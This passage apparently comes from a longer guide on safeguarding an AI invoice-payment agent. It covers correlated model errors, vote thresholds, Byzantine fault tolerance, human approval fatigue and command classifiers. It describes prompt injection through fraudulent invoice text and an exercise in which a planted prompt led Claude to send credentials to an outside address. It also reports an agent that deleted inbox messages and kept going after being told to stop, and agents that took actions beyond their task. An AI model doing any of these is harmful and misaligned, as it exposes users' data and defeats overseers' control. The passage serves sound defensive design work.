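Checking invoices takes more reading and judgement than programming does, and models share errors in that kind of work too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 90.5% correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 scored only 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the correct answer often lost the vote. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer.

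The vote included some weak models, the worst scoring 57.7%, but they do not explain the result alone, because a vote of 15 models with the same individual scores and independent errors would have reached about 98%. The vote did beat 11 of the 15 models, so it could still be useful to a company that does not know which model is best. However, testing the models on past cases with known answers would identify the best one, and usually costs less than running all 15.

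The company could instead accept only unanimous answers and refer everything else to a person. In this test, it would have referred at least 205 of the 305 questions and still accepted up to five wrong answers. Several of the hardest questions depended on a document that the models had not received or on a court ruling issued after their training. Another model with the same gaps would not have helped, but supplying the document might have.

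An older study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern across many more models. It examined two public collections of multiple-choice results, one covering 349 models and the other 71. When two models in the smaller collection both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In the larger collection, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

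Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. In Nogueira and colleagues' programming tests, by contrast, stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. The studies used different tasks and measurements. Nogueira and colleagues counted how often two programs failed the same test, while Kim and Garg's team measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Two models could rarely be wrong together but still give the same answer whenever they were. It is unclear from this evidence whether better models will make voting more or less useful, so relying on the next generation to be more diverse would be risky.

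Shared errors also weaken a checker that reviews another model's work instead of voting. If both models are wrong about the same thing, the checker will approve the mistake. Goel and colleagues had models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. A large model in Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test. Across all nine judges, models received higher marks when their mistakes resembled the judge's, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. The company should therefore choose its agent and its checker from different families.

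Using models from different companies does not guarantee independent errors either. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. All three models tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen, and averaging their answers would not remove this shared bias. These models are now old, and forecasting differs from checking a document, but deciding whether an unusual charge is plausible takes a similar kind of judgement.

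### When copies of one model are enough

Voting works much better when the errors are random slips. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system made every move correctly using only GPT-4.1-mini, a small, inexpensive model.

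The system made a separate request for each move. The model received the current position, the previous move and a strategy for solving the puzzle, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. The system kept requesting answers until one was ahead of every other by three votes. If the correct answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the chance that it wins with a required lead of k votes is:

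pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With an error rate of one in a thousand and a lead of three, the chance of choosing the wrong move is about one in a billion. The chance of any mistake over the whole puzzle is about 0.1%. Without voting, the model would make about a thousand mistakes.

The method depended on each step being tiny and on the researchers supplying the strategy, so the model never had to work out how to solve the puzzle. The correct answer also had to be the most likely one at every step, because voting makes a model's most common answer win more often, whether or not it is right. If the model is right only 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%, requiring a three-vote lead reduces the chance of a correct result to about 23%.

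The errors also had to be largely unrelated from one request to the next. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled steps, no step was wrong both times. But in the full run, some steps were wrong more than once, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. To reduce these repeated errors, the system discarded answers that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, apparently because the model kept generating text after its reasoning had become confused.

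Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle perfectly, so the experiment is evidence about voting, not a recommendation to use it for this task. Part of the invoice agent's work does meet the conditions. Copying the total from a clearly printed invoice is a small step with one correct answer, and repeated readings could catch an occasional slip such as reading $2,000.00 as $200,000. The company could also discard any reading that is not a plain number. Voting is much less suitable for deciding whether a freight charge is legitimate, because the model may make the same mistake every time.

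### Choosing a check that fails for different reasons

Checking an invoice with several copies of one model gives little protection if someone wrote the invoice to deceive them. Suppose a fraudster hides a false statement in it that the goods have arrived, and this convinces the model 90% of the time. Even if three copies responded independently, at least two would be deceived 97% of the time, and the fraudster would win a majority vote. In practice, the copies have the same training and read the same words, so text that works on one will probably work on the others.

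Models from different families make the fraudster's task harder, since the same text has to deceive at least two of them. They also reduce accidental errors more than copies of one model do, as the programming tests showed. But a determined attacker can still prepare text that gets past several models. If the attacker can control one of the checkers, the company also needs a different voting rule.

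A check that uses different information is usually stronger. If a dishonest supplier bills $12,000 for a $2,000 order, three models will all read $12,000 correctly from the invoice, but their agreement is no evidence that the company owes the money. A checker that receives the purchase order and the warehouse's delivery record, but not the supplier's text, can detect the overcharge without being exposed to instructions hidden in the invoice. Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky's *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity* describes the same idea in nuclear plants, where protection systems have parallel channels, each of which reads its own plant data and can trigger a shutdown.

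Separate records still have to come from separate sources. If the agent copies the delivery quantity from the invoice into the warehouse's records, the checker will compare the supplier's claim with itself. An employee who can edit both records could also make both wrong. The company should trace each piece of evidence to whoever supplied it, as it traced the paths from outside text to payments.

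When a rule can be stated precisely, an ordinary program is a better check than another model. No sentence in an invoice can make the payment service treat $12,000 as equal to $2,000. The service can still contain programming mistakes, and if the company uses coding agents to write both the service and its backup, the agents may well make the same mistakes in both. The service also cannot judge cases that its rules do not cover. For the freight charge, the company might have the program accept charges up to an agreed percentage of the order and send larger charges to a model from a different family. A clerk would decide when the two models disagree.

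The company can measure how much its models' errors overlap before it relies on them. It could run two models on 10,000 past invoices, about ten weeks' worth, for which clerks have established the correct decisions. Suppose each model is wrong on 100. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to be wrong on about one invoice. If both are wrong on ten, their errors coincide ten times as often as they would by chance, a ratio Bishop calls the dependency factor, and a tenth of each model's errors are shared. The company should also test difficult invoices and deliberately deceptive ones, and report those results separately, because a good result on routine invoices could hide a complete overlap in errors on the rest.

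Such a test can reveal a large overlap, but it cannot prove that shared errors are extremely rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at very high levels of reliability. To be 95% confident that two models are wrong together on fewer than one invoice in a million, the company would have to check about three million invoices and find no shared errors. At 200 invoices a day and 250 working days a year, that would take 60 years, and the result would apply only if the models and the invoices stayed the same.

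## Choosing a voting rule when a checker may be compromised

An uncompromised checker gets some invoices wrong, but an attacker who takes it over, perhaps by stealing the password of the engineer who maintains it, can make it vote their way every time. Its past accuracy is then irrelevant, and the company needs to know how many votes the attacker would have to control to decide the outcome.

### How many approvals to require

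Suppose a payment goes ahead when at least k of n checkers approve it. An attacker must control k checkers to force through a false payment, and n − k + 1 to block a genuine one, because that leaves only k − 1 honest votes. The table gives the results for three checkers, assuming for illustration that an attacker has an independent 5% chance of controlling each one.

| Approvals required | Checkers needed to force a false approval | Chance of this | Checkers needed to block a true approval | Chance of this |
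|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 14.3% | 3 | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 0.7% | 2 | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 0.01% | 1 | 14.3% |

With a single checker, the risk of a false payment and the risk of blocking would both be 5%. Requiring one approval out of three makes a false payment more likely than that, and requiring all three makes blocking more likely. Only requiring two out of three reduces both risks. These are the chances that an attacker controls enough checkers at a given moment, not error rates per invoice. An attacker who controls enough checkers to approve payments can pass every forged invoice until someone notices, so the company still needs its payment ceilings.

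For payments, the company should lean towards unanimity. A blocked payment goes to a clerk and arrives late, while money sent on a false invoice may be unrecoverable. But unanimity delays some genuine payments even when nobody is attacking, because honest checkers sometimes refuse by mistake. If each checker wrongly refuses 2% of genuine invoices, independently of the others, requiring all three approvals holds up about 12 of the 200 invoices a day. Requiring two holds up about one every four days. The company could reasonably require two approvals for small payments to established suppliers and three for large ones.

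An emergency shutdown should use the opposite rule, under which any one checker can stop the agent. An attacker would then have to control all three checkers to keep a misbehaving agent running, and a false alarm would only delay some payments. The choice is harder when stopping is dangerous. Schneider (1990), in *Replication Management using the State Machine Approach*, gives the example of an aircraft wing flap that moves in whichever direction most of its actuators push. No flap position is always safe, so majority voting is the sensible rule.

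Majority rule makes sense only if the checkers answer the same question. Suppose one checker looks for the delivery record while the other two compare the invoice with the purchase order. If the goods never arrived, those two could outvote the only checker with evidence of the problem. Checkers that examine different facts should each have a veto.

The table also assumes that the checkers fail independently. If one engineer can update all three checkers with one password, whoever steals the password controls all three votes. A 1% chance of such a compromise raises the risk of a unanimous false approval from 0.01% to about 1%.

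### Why agreement can take four parties

If a reliable program counts the votes, 2f + 1 checkers can tolerate f compromised ones. The company sets the threshold at f + 1 votes. The attacker's f votes are too few to reach that threshold, and the f + 1 honest checkers can reach it without them. For f = 1, this is the two-out-of-three rule.

More checkers are needed when no one can be trusted to count the votes. Each checker then has to learn the others' votes and act on the result, but a compromised checker can tell one checker that it approves and another that it refuses. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault, a fault in which a component may behave in any way, including sending different messages to different parties. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) introduced the name by describing generals around a besieged city, some of them traitors, who communicate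 only by messenger. A commander sends an order to the lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent.

Three generals cannot guarantee this if one is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 says the commander told him to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 cannot tell which. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 has to attack. Lieutenant 1 must therefore always follow the commander's direct order, and by the same reasoning so must Lieutenant 2. A treacherous commander can then make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

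The result extends to larger groups. If 3f generals could tolerate f traitors, three generals could each simulate f of them and so tolerate one traitor, which is impossible. Tolerating f traitors therefore requires at least 3f + 1 generals.

A commander and three lieutenants can tolerate one traitor among them if each lieutenant passes on the order to the other two and follows the majority of the three versions. If a lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two true copies and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, the three loyal lieutenants all have the same three versions and make the same decision.

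With signatures that nobody can forge, three parties are enough, because the lieutenants can compare their orders and see that the commander signed conflicting ones. This works only if messages arrive within a known time. If they can take arbitrarily long, nobody can tell a silent traitor from a slow messenger, and 3f + 1 parties are necessary even with signatures.

If up to f of n parties may be faulty, ruling out contradictory decisions requires n to be at least 3f + 1. The faulty parties may never reply, so nobody can safely wait for more than n − f replies. Two decisions could then rest on different groups of n − f parties, which share at least n − 2f members. At least one shared member must be honest, so n − 2f must be at least f + 1, which gives the minimum of 3f + 1. *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance using Trusted Execution Environment* (2021) describes what happens with only three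 parties. A faulty party sends different proposals to the other two and tells each that it supports the proposal it sent them. Each counts two votes out of three, and they carry out contradictory proposals.

A small trusted counter attached to each party can prevent this. It certifies every statement the party makes and gives each the next number in sequence. *Vivisecting the Dissection* (Bessani, Correia and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a faulty leader that makes conflicting statements numbered 47 and 55. The others detect the conflict if they receive both, and if the leader withholds number 47, they see the gap and accept nothing after 46. Even a compromised party then cannot get two others to accept contradictory statements, so two groups need to share only one member, honest or not. That overlap requires n − 2f to be at least 1, which reduces the total to 2f + 1.

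The saving depends on the counter. *uBFT* (2022) assumes that the trusted part can crash but never misbehave, and recommends making it as small as possible. According to Bessani and colleagues, nothing may bypass the trusted part, no outsider may be able to tamper with it, and someone must verify that it deserves trust. These requirements are much the same as those for a reference monitor.

### Letting the payment service count

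The invoice company can count the votes in its payment service. Schneider warns that a separate vote counter is a single point of failure, but having the program that uses the result also count the votes avoids this problem. An attacker who controls the payment service already has the bank credentials and does not need approval. The company would need four copies of the service, or three with trusted counters, only if it wanted payments to continue safely after an attacker takes over one copy.

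The checkers also have to vote on the same request. Lamport and colleagues point out that even working components can disagree if they read a value while it is changing, as when two processors read a clock just as it advances. At the invoice company, someone might edit a purchase order between two checks. A compromised agent could also show the checkers a request for $2,000 and then submit one for $20,000.

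The payment service can prevent both by making a fixed copy of the request and the records, and sending each checker what it needs from that copy. Each checker returns a signed vote that identifies the copy. The service accepts one vote per checker and treats any vote missing at the deadline as a refusal. This takes little code, and the votes can arrive in any order.

### When agents have to talk their way to agreement

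Some systems instead have agents discuss a question until they agree. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested this on a task with nothing at stake. Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50. In each round, every agent sent the others a proposed number and a short justification, then voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It counted as a success if all the honest agents had settled on the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

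The researchers ran 600 games without disruptive agents, in groups of 4, 8 and 16, using Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Only 41.6% of the games succeeded. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its games and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of 4 to 33.3% in groups of 16. An ordinary program that always chose the lowest proposal would have succeeded every time in one round. Mentioning that malicious agents might be present lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, though none were.

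Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four disruptive agents to eight honest ones running Qwen3-14B, and ran 25 games for each number of disruptive agents. They report that even one disruptive agent made the success rate collapse. Most failed games ran out of time, and the honest agents rarely settled on a corrupted number. A single disruptive agent could not block the decision with its vote, since stopping took only six of the nine votes and eight agents were honest, so it did its damage through the discussion. Running out of time is a fairly safe failure for a payment, because no money moves, but it could be disastrous for an emergency shutdown.

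The experiment probably understates what current models can do. It used two small models from one family, and the larger one did far better. The honest agents' instructions were also inconsistent: one line required all agents to propose the same number, and another required only the honest ones to, which may have caused some of the stalemates. But the disruptive agents followed only one strategy and had to send everyone the same message, so a real attacker would have more options.

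Jo and Park (2025) report a more robust method in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, one that avoids discussion almost entirely. Worker agents answer a question separately, and evaluator agents separately score every answer on five criteria. A program then combines the scores by finding their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A few extreme scores cannot move this point far.

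In one example with eight honest evaluators, this system still chose a correct answer after the researchers added six malicious evaluators. With seven, it chose the malicious answer, even though honest evaluators were still the majority. The malicious answers contained advertisements and altered numbers, so honest evaluators could easily mark them down. A more plausible forgery might have won with fewer malicious evaluators. The evaluators took about 221 seconds to reach a decision, which is too slow for many emergencies.

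*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which agents exchange answers. Each agent scores the answers it receives, discards up to a fixed number that score below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. An earlier method, CP-WBFT, relied on agents' reported confidence in their own answers, so a malicious agent could gain influence by claiming to be certain. Lee and colleagues compared the two methods on competition mathematics problems, with four honest agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and three malicious agents. The honest agents' accuracy fell from 100% to 10% with CP-WBFT, but only to 93% with the new method.

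The same experiment is a good argument for simply counting votes. The four honest agents were right on every problem before they exchanged answers, so a program that took the majority of the seven original answers would have scored 100%. Discussion helped weaker models more. In a test with small open-weight models, the new method raised the weaker honest agents' accuracy from about 43% to between 55% and 60%, and the stronger ones' from 68% to about 71%. Lee and colleagues tested only groups of seven or nine agents, one kind of attack, and tasks without tools.

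When authorising an action, it is safer to have ordinary code count the checkers' votes. The count always finishes by the deadline, and a compromised checker can only vote, not send the others text that might persuade or instruct them. The company can therefore calculate how many checkers an attacker must compromise, which is impossible if one persuasive agent might sway the rest. If discussion improves the answers, agents can discuss the payment request while they prepare it, before separate checkers vote.

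### How an extra checker can do harm

Every checker needs a login, software updates, and access to company records. A voting rule limits what a compromised checker can approve, but it does not stop the checker from leaking what it can read. If all three checkers can see suppliers' contract prices, an attacker who controls any one of them can see those prices too. The chance of that is 14.3%, whether the company requires one approval or three, compared with 5% for a single checker. A compromised checker that can message other agents could also spread hostile instructions through the whole network, as Chu warns.

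The political scientist Scott Sagan made a broader case against adding protectors in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). The United States rushed to deploy more guards at its nuclear facilities after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Sagan warned that the extra guards could make the facilities less secure.

One reason is that an added component can introduce a fault that defeats the whole system. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) explains Sagan's comparison with aircraft engines. An extra engine helps if another stops working, but it could also catch fire and destroy the plane. Among guards, the equivalent is an insider who helps the attackers. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. Under the one-out-of-three rule, as with the engine fire, any single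 component can cause the disaster. With ten checkers that could each release a payment alone, the 14.3% risk would rise to 40%.

Sagan also argued that people check less carefully when they know others are checking. The design expert Don Norman illustrates this in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) with NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed it before it crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. Norman suspects that having so many reviewers contributed to the failure, although one case cannot prove that fewer would have found the fault. At the invoice company, a clerk may skim a payment that three models have already approved.

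Finally, people who feel protected may take more risks. A manager might ask for a higher payment cap because three checkers now review every invoice. The company should not count on the checkers when it calculates its worst-case loss, because that calculation assumes a successful attack.

Sagan's critics accepted that these effects exist but questioned their size. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, noted that no public data showed how strong they were. In Sagan's illustrative model, one guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard reduces everyone's individual effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn instead assumed that each additional guard reduces individual effectiveness by 15% of its current value. The force's combined effectiveness then peaks at about 92% with five guards and never falls to zero, whereas in Sagan's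 version it peaks at about 84% with two. Bunn recommended settling the question with mock attacks, which US nuclear plants already stage. Yellman (2006) also argued that Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy.

Ghaffarzadegan simulated insider threats, shirking and overconfidence, and found that adding guards could make security worse because of insiders. Shirking aggravated the problem, but overconfidence did not cause it. The result follows largely from the simulation's assumption that infiltration becomes easier when an organisation hires more guards than it can supervise. It still suggests expanding supervision along with the guard force.

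Bunn adds that a larger force can keep two people present wherever one insider could cause a catastrophe. Russia's nuclear weapons guards require three people. Such a rule is an approval threshold applied to people, and it works only if nobody can bypass it by acting alone.

The invoice company can limit the harm from extra checkers by keeping them separate and giving each as little access as possible. A checker that compares amounts needs the invoice and order totals, but not bank credentials, email, internet access or the rest of the contract. It should be able to return only a signed approval or refusal. Each checker should run under its own account, and no single engineer should be able to change enough of them to reach the threshold. Neither the models nor the clerks should see other votes before casting their own.

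These precautions make another checker less dangerous, but somebody still has to maintain it and protect its login. If a third model catches almost nothing that the first two miss, the company is probably safer without it.

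## Placing human approval where it adds protection

Adding a person to a set of AI checkers can give more protection than adding another model, because people tend to make different mistakes from models. A forged delivery note may pass checks by three models, but a clerk may remember that the warehouse was closed that day. The clerk can also phone the supplier and be held accountable for the decision.

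There is some evidence from medicine that this works. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial in which cardiologists found clinically significant invented details in 6.5% of an AI system's responses. The doctors usually noticed such details, and supervising the system led to fewer errors overall. But they were specialists judging cases in their own field. A clerk is much less able to catch an agent's errors when there are hundreds of requests to review, only a few seconds for each, or nothing to go on but the agent's own summary.

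### Why people approve almost everything

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user for permission before running most commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the rate at 97%. Anthropic calls the underlying problem approval fatigue, meaning that people who see many requests stop paying close attention to them.

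Neither figure proves that people approve without reading. If 95% of an agent's commands are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer will approve 95% of them. Anthropic does not report how many requests were dangerous, or how many of the dangerous ones users refused. It is more informative that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them but only 3% of individual permission requests. They evidently do object to some of what they are asked to approve, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

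In a later direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, though the testers who got that far may have been the ones who clicked fastest. At the invoice company, a clerk who approved every payment would pass 50 approvals after two hours.

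An automatic classifier, a model that decides whether to block each command, stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). People caught only six that it missed. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was about to make the classifier the default, and the testers were not risking their own files. Still, a person who skims every request seems to add very little to a good automatic check.

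Human approval also protects less when the prompt doesn't explain what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Prompts typically showed a command instead of its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

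### Why people follow a wrong recommendation

Even a reviewer with few requests may simply follow the AI's recommendation. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people each chose three of five job candidates to interview. The researchers matched the quality of the candidates' work histories and used names and club memberships to signal race. Without AI recommendations, or with balanced ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When a simulated AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. This happened whichever group the AI favoured, so existing prejudice cannot explain it.

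Participants had four minutes per decision and little in the applications to contradict the AI. A clerk comparing an invoice with a purchase order has firmer evidence, but may still miss the AI's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, even though the correct answer was in the image, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

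### Replacing prompts with boundaries or automatic decisions

One way to reduce the number of approval requests is to set boundaries within which the agent needs no permission. Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code that lets the agent read files and write in its project folder but blocks network access by default. Anthropic found that this cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use, though that figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented.

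Boundaries can also protect a user who has been deceived. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an exercise in which a researcher sent an employee a prompt that looked like routine work, and the employee ran it. The prompt contained instructions to send stored cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Blocking the connection would have helped, but a check based on what the user wanted could not, because the user had made the request. Anthropic recommends absolute boundaries wherever approving an exception takes expertise that the typical user lacks. The invoice company's payment service already enforces such a boundary by refusing unregistered accounts without asking a clerk.

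When a simple boundary can't determine whether an action should be allowed, Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to win approval. In Anthropic's early tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. Because there were only 52 of these, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

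Anthropic also found that, among real sessions its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The company did not assign users to a mode at random, so other differences may explain part of the gap. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. That advice is compatible with its testers' poor results if approval requests are rare enough for people to read them properly.

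### What rare fraud does to a reviewer's habits

An alarm can select the payments that deserve a clerk's attention, but most of its warnings will be false if fraud is rare. For illustration, let one invoice in 2,000 be fraudulent, and let the alarm catch 90% of fraudulent invoices and wrongly flag 1% of honest ones. Over 2,000 invoices, or ten working days, it will flag an average of 0.9 fraudulent invoices and about 20 honest ones:

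share of alarms that are true = 0.9 / (0.9 + 20) ≈ 4.3%, or about one in 23

The clerk sees about two alarms a day and a real fraud about once every 11 working days. A clerk who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 96% of the time, and might not discover a missed fraud until long after the money had gone. Daily experience therefore encourages the clerk to ignore the alarms.

Reducing false alarms would raise the share of alarms that are true much more than catching the last few frauds would. If the alarm flagged only 0.1% of honest invoices, nearly one alarm in three would be true. If it instead caught every fraud but still flagged 1% of honest invoices, the share would rise only to one in 21. The original alarm is still useful, because a flagged invoice is about 86 times as likely to be fraudulent as an average one. The company should tell the clerk to expect about 22 false alarms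 for each true one, so that the clerk doesn't think the alarm is broken after a long run of false ones.

### Reviewing all 200 payments or the 10 largest

The company must also decide which payments a clerk reviews when no alarm has sounded. A careful review takes ten minutes, so reviewing all 200 payments would take more than four full-time clerks. A clerk with 100 minutes could spend 30 seconds on each payment or ten minutes on each of the 10 largest.

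The comparison below uses illustrative figures. It assumes that a quick look catches 14% of frauds, roughly as in Anthropic's test, and a careful review catches 80%. It also assumes that the 10 largest payments make up 40% of the day's money and that large invoices are as likely to be fraudulent as small ones.

| | All 200 payments | 10 largest payments |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each payment | 30 seconds | 10 minutes |
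| Share of frauds caught | 14% | 4% |
| Share of stolen money caught | 14% | 32% |

Reviewing the largest payments saves more money but misses most frauds, and a fraudster who learns the rule will send smaller invoices. To counter this, the company can also review a few random payments. If a clerk checks five of the other 190 each day, and a supplier sends 50 small false invoices on different days, the clerk has about a 74% chance of reviewing at least one of them. With the 10 largest payments and two alarms, this makes 17 reviews a day, which take just under three hours.

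A fixed threshold is easier to apply than "the 10 largest", which nobody can identify until all the day's invoices have arrived. The threshold should apply to each supplier's total over, say, a week. Otherwise a supplier could avoid review by splitting one large bill into several small ones.

### Who approves what

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. They suggest human checkpoints for system resets, outgoing network connections and deletion of critical records. Requests to delete logs should stay in quarantine until a person reviews them.

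The guidance does not define the boundary between moderate and high stakes. Under the earlier grading of actions, every payment is high stakes, so a clerk would have to approve all 200. Because its ceilings limit the total loss, the company could reasonably treat payments of up to $20,000 as moderate stakes and leave most of them to automated checkers. A person would approve larger payments and the first payment to any new account. Changing a supplier's bank details or raising a payment cap could require two people's approval, since either change affects many later payments.

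The agencies advise that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. An agent that is following a fraudster's instructions has no reason to ask for approval. Even without an attacker, an agent can fail to follow an instruction to ask. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox and continued when told to stop. At the invoice company, the payment service should therefore hold every payment above the threshold for human approval, whatever the agent requests.

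Leaving the choice to each user has problems too. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent that took 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond its task, such as reading the user's bank transactions. People asked to approve or reject every action let through 40% of these excessive actions. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about.

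Some of these actions were fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed. Without that action, the first group's approval rate falls to 32%. Yan also put later recruits only in the rule-setting group, so assignment was not fully random. But the results are a good reason for the company to prohibit the actions it never wants instead of asking a clerk about them each time.

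### When one person is not enough

The two-person rule requires two authorised people to take part in an action so that neither can carry it out alone. The US Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) applies it to nuclear weapons, to prevent a lone person from performing an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure. At least two authorised people must be present during any task in the "no-lone zones" around the weapons. In American missile silos, the two launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both in the time allowed, as The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains.

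The US Air Force requires more than the presence of two people. Both must be certified as reliable, know the safety requirements of the task, and be able to detect a wrong act promptly. A second clerk who doesn't know what a normal order looks like would fail the last requirement, and could watch a fraud happen without stopping it.

Two approvals at the invoice company are independent only if no single problem can easily make both wrong. Each clerk needs a separate login that the other cannot use or reset. If one manages the other, the junior clerk may not feel free to refuse. They should also use different evidence where possible. For example, one could compare the invoice with the order while the other calls the supplier on a number already on file. If each clerk independently misses 20% of frauds, only 4% will get past both, but that figure could stay close to 20% if both rely on the same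 misleading summary. As with the automated checkers, neither clerk should see the other's decision before making their own.

The Air Force allows exceptions when an emergency immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security. The company should be wary of copying this for payments, because a fraudster can easily claim that an invoice is urgent. In an emergency, one person should be able to stop a payment but not release one.

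### What a good approval request contains

The payment service should prepare the request from its fixed copy of the records and not use the agent's description, for the same reason that Claude Code hides the agent's explanations from its classifier. A request might contain the following.

| What the clerk needs to know | What the request shows | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Pay $24,600 to Harrow Paper, account ending 4471 | The exact instruction for the bank |
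| Evidence | The original invoice beside the order and delivery record | The mailbox, purchasing and the warehouse |
| Reason for review | Above $20,000, and the account changed nine days ago | The payment rules and supplier register |
| Whether it can be undone | Cancellable until 4 p.m., after which the money may be lost | The bank's terms |

The clerk should examine the evidence and record a first decision before seeing the automated checkers' results. Those results can still be useful afterwards, especially if they disagree. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT that contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Some of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case, based on three models from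 different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Such a rating would probably help the invoice company less, because errors are much rarer in its work and a good forgery might get a green rating from all three models.

A payment request should reach the clerk who approves it before the first step that is hard to reverse, while there is still time to investigate. If the deadline passes without an answer, the payment should wait. Refusing should take no more effort than approving, and the clerk should be able to ask for more evidence instead of doing either. Managers also have to accept some late payments, because a clerk judged on how quickly the queue empties will learn to approve requests without checking them properly.

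## Planning how the system stops, falls back and recovers

When nobody answers an approval request in time, the payment waits, and a short delay does little harm. The invoice company can handle most other failures the same way, by stopping the system. An aircraft's flight controller can't simply stop during a flight, so its designers have to provide a backup that keeps the aircraft flying.

### Which systems can safely stop

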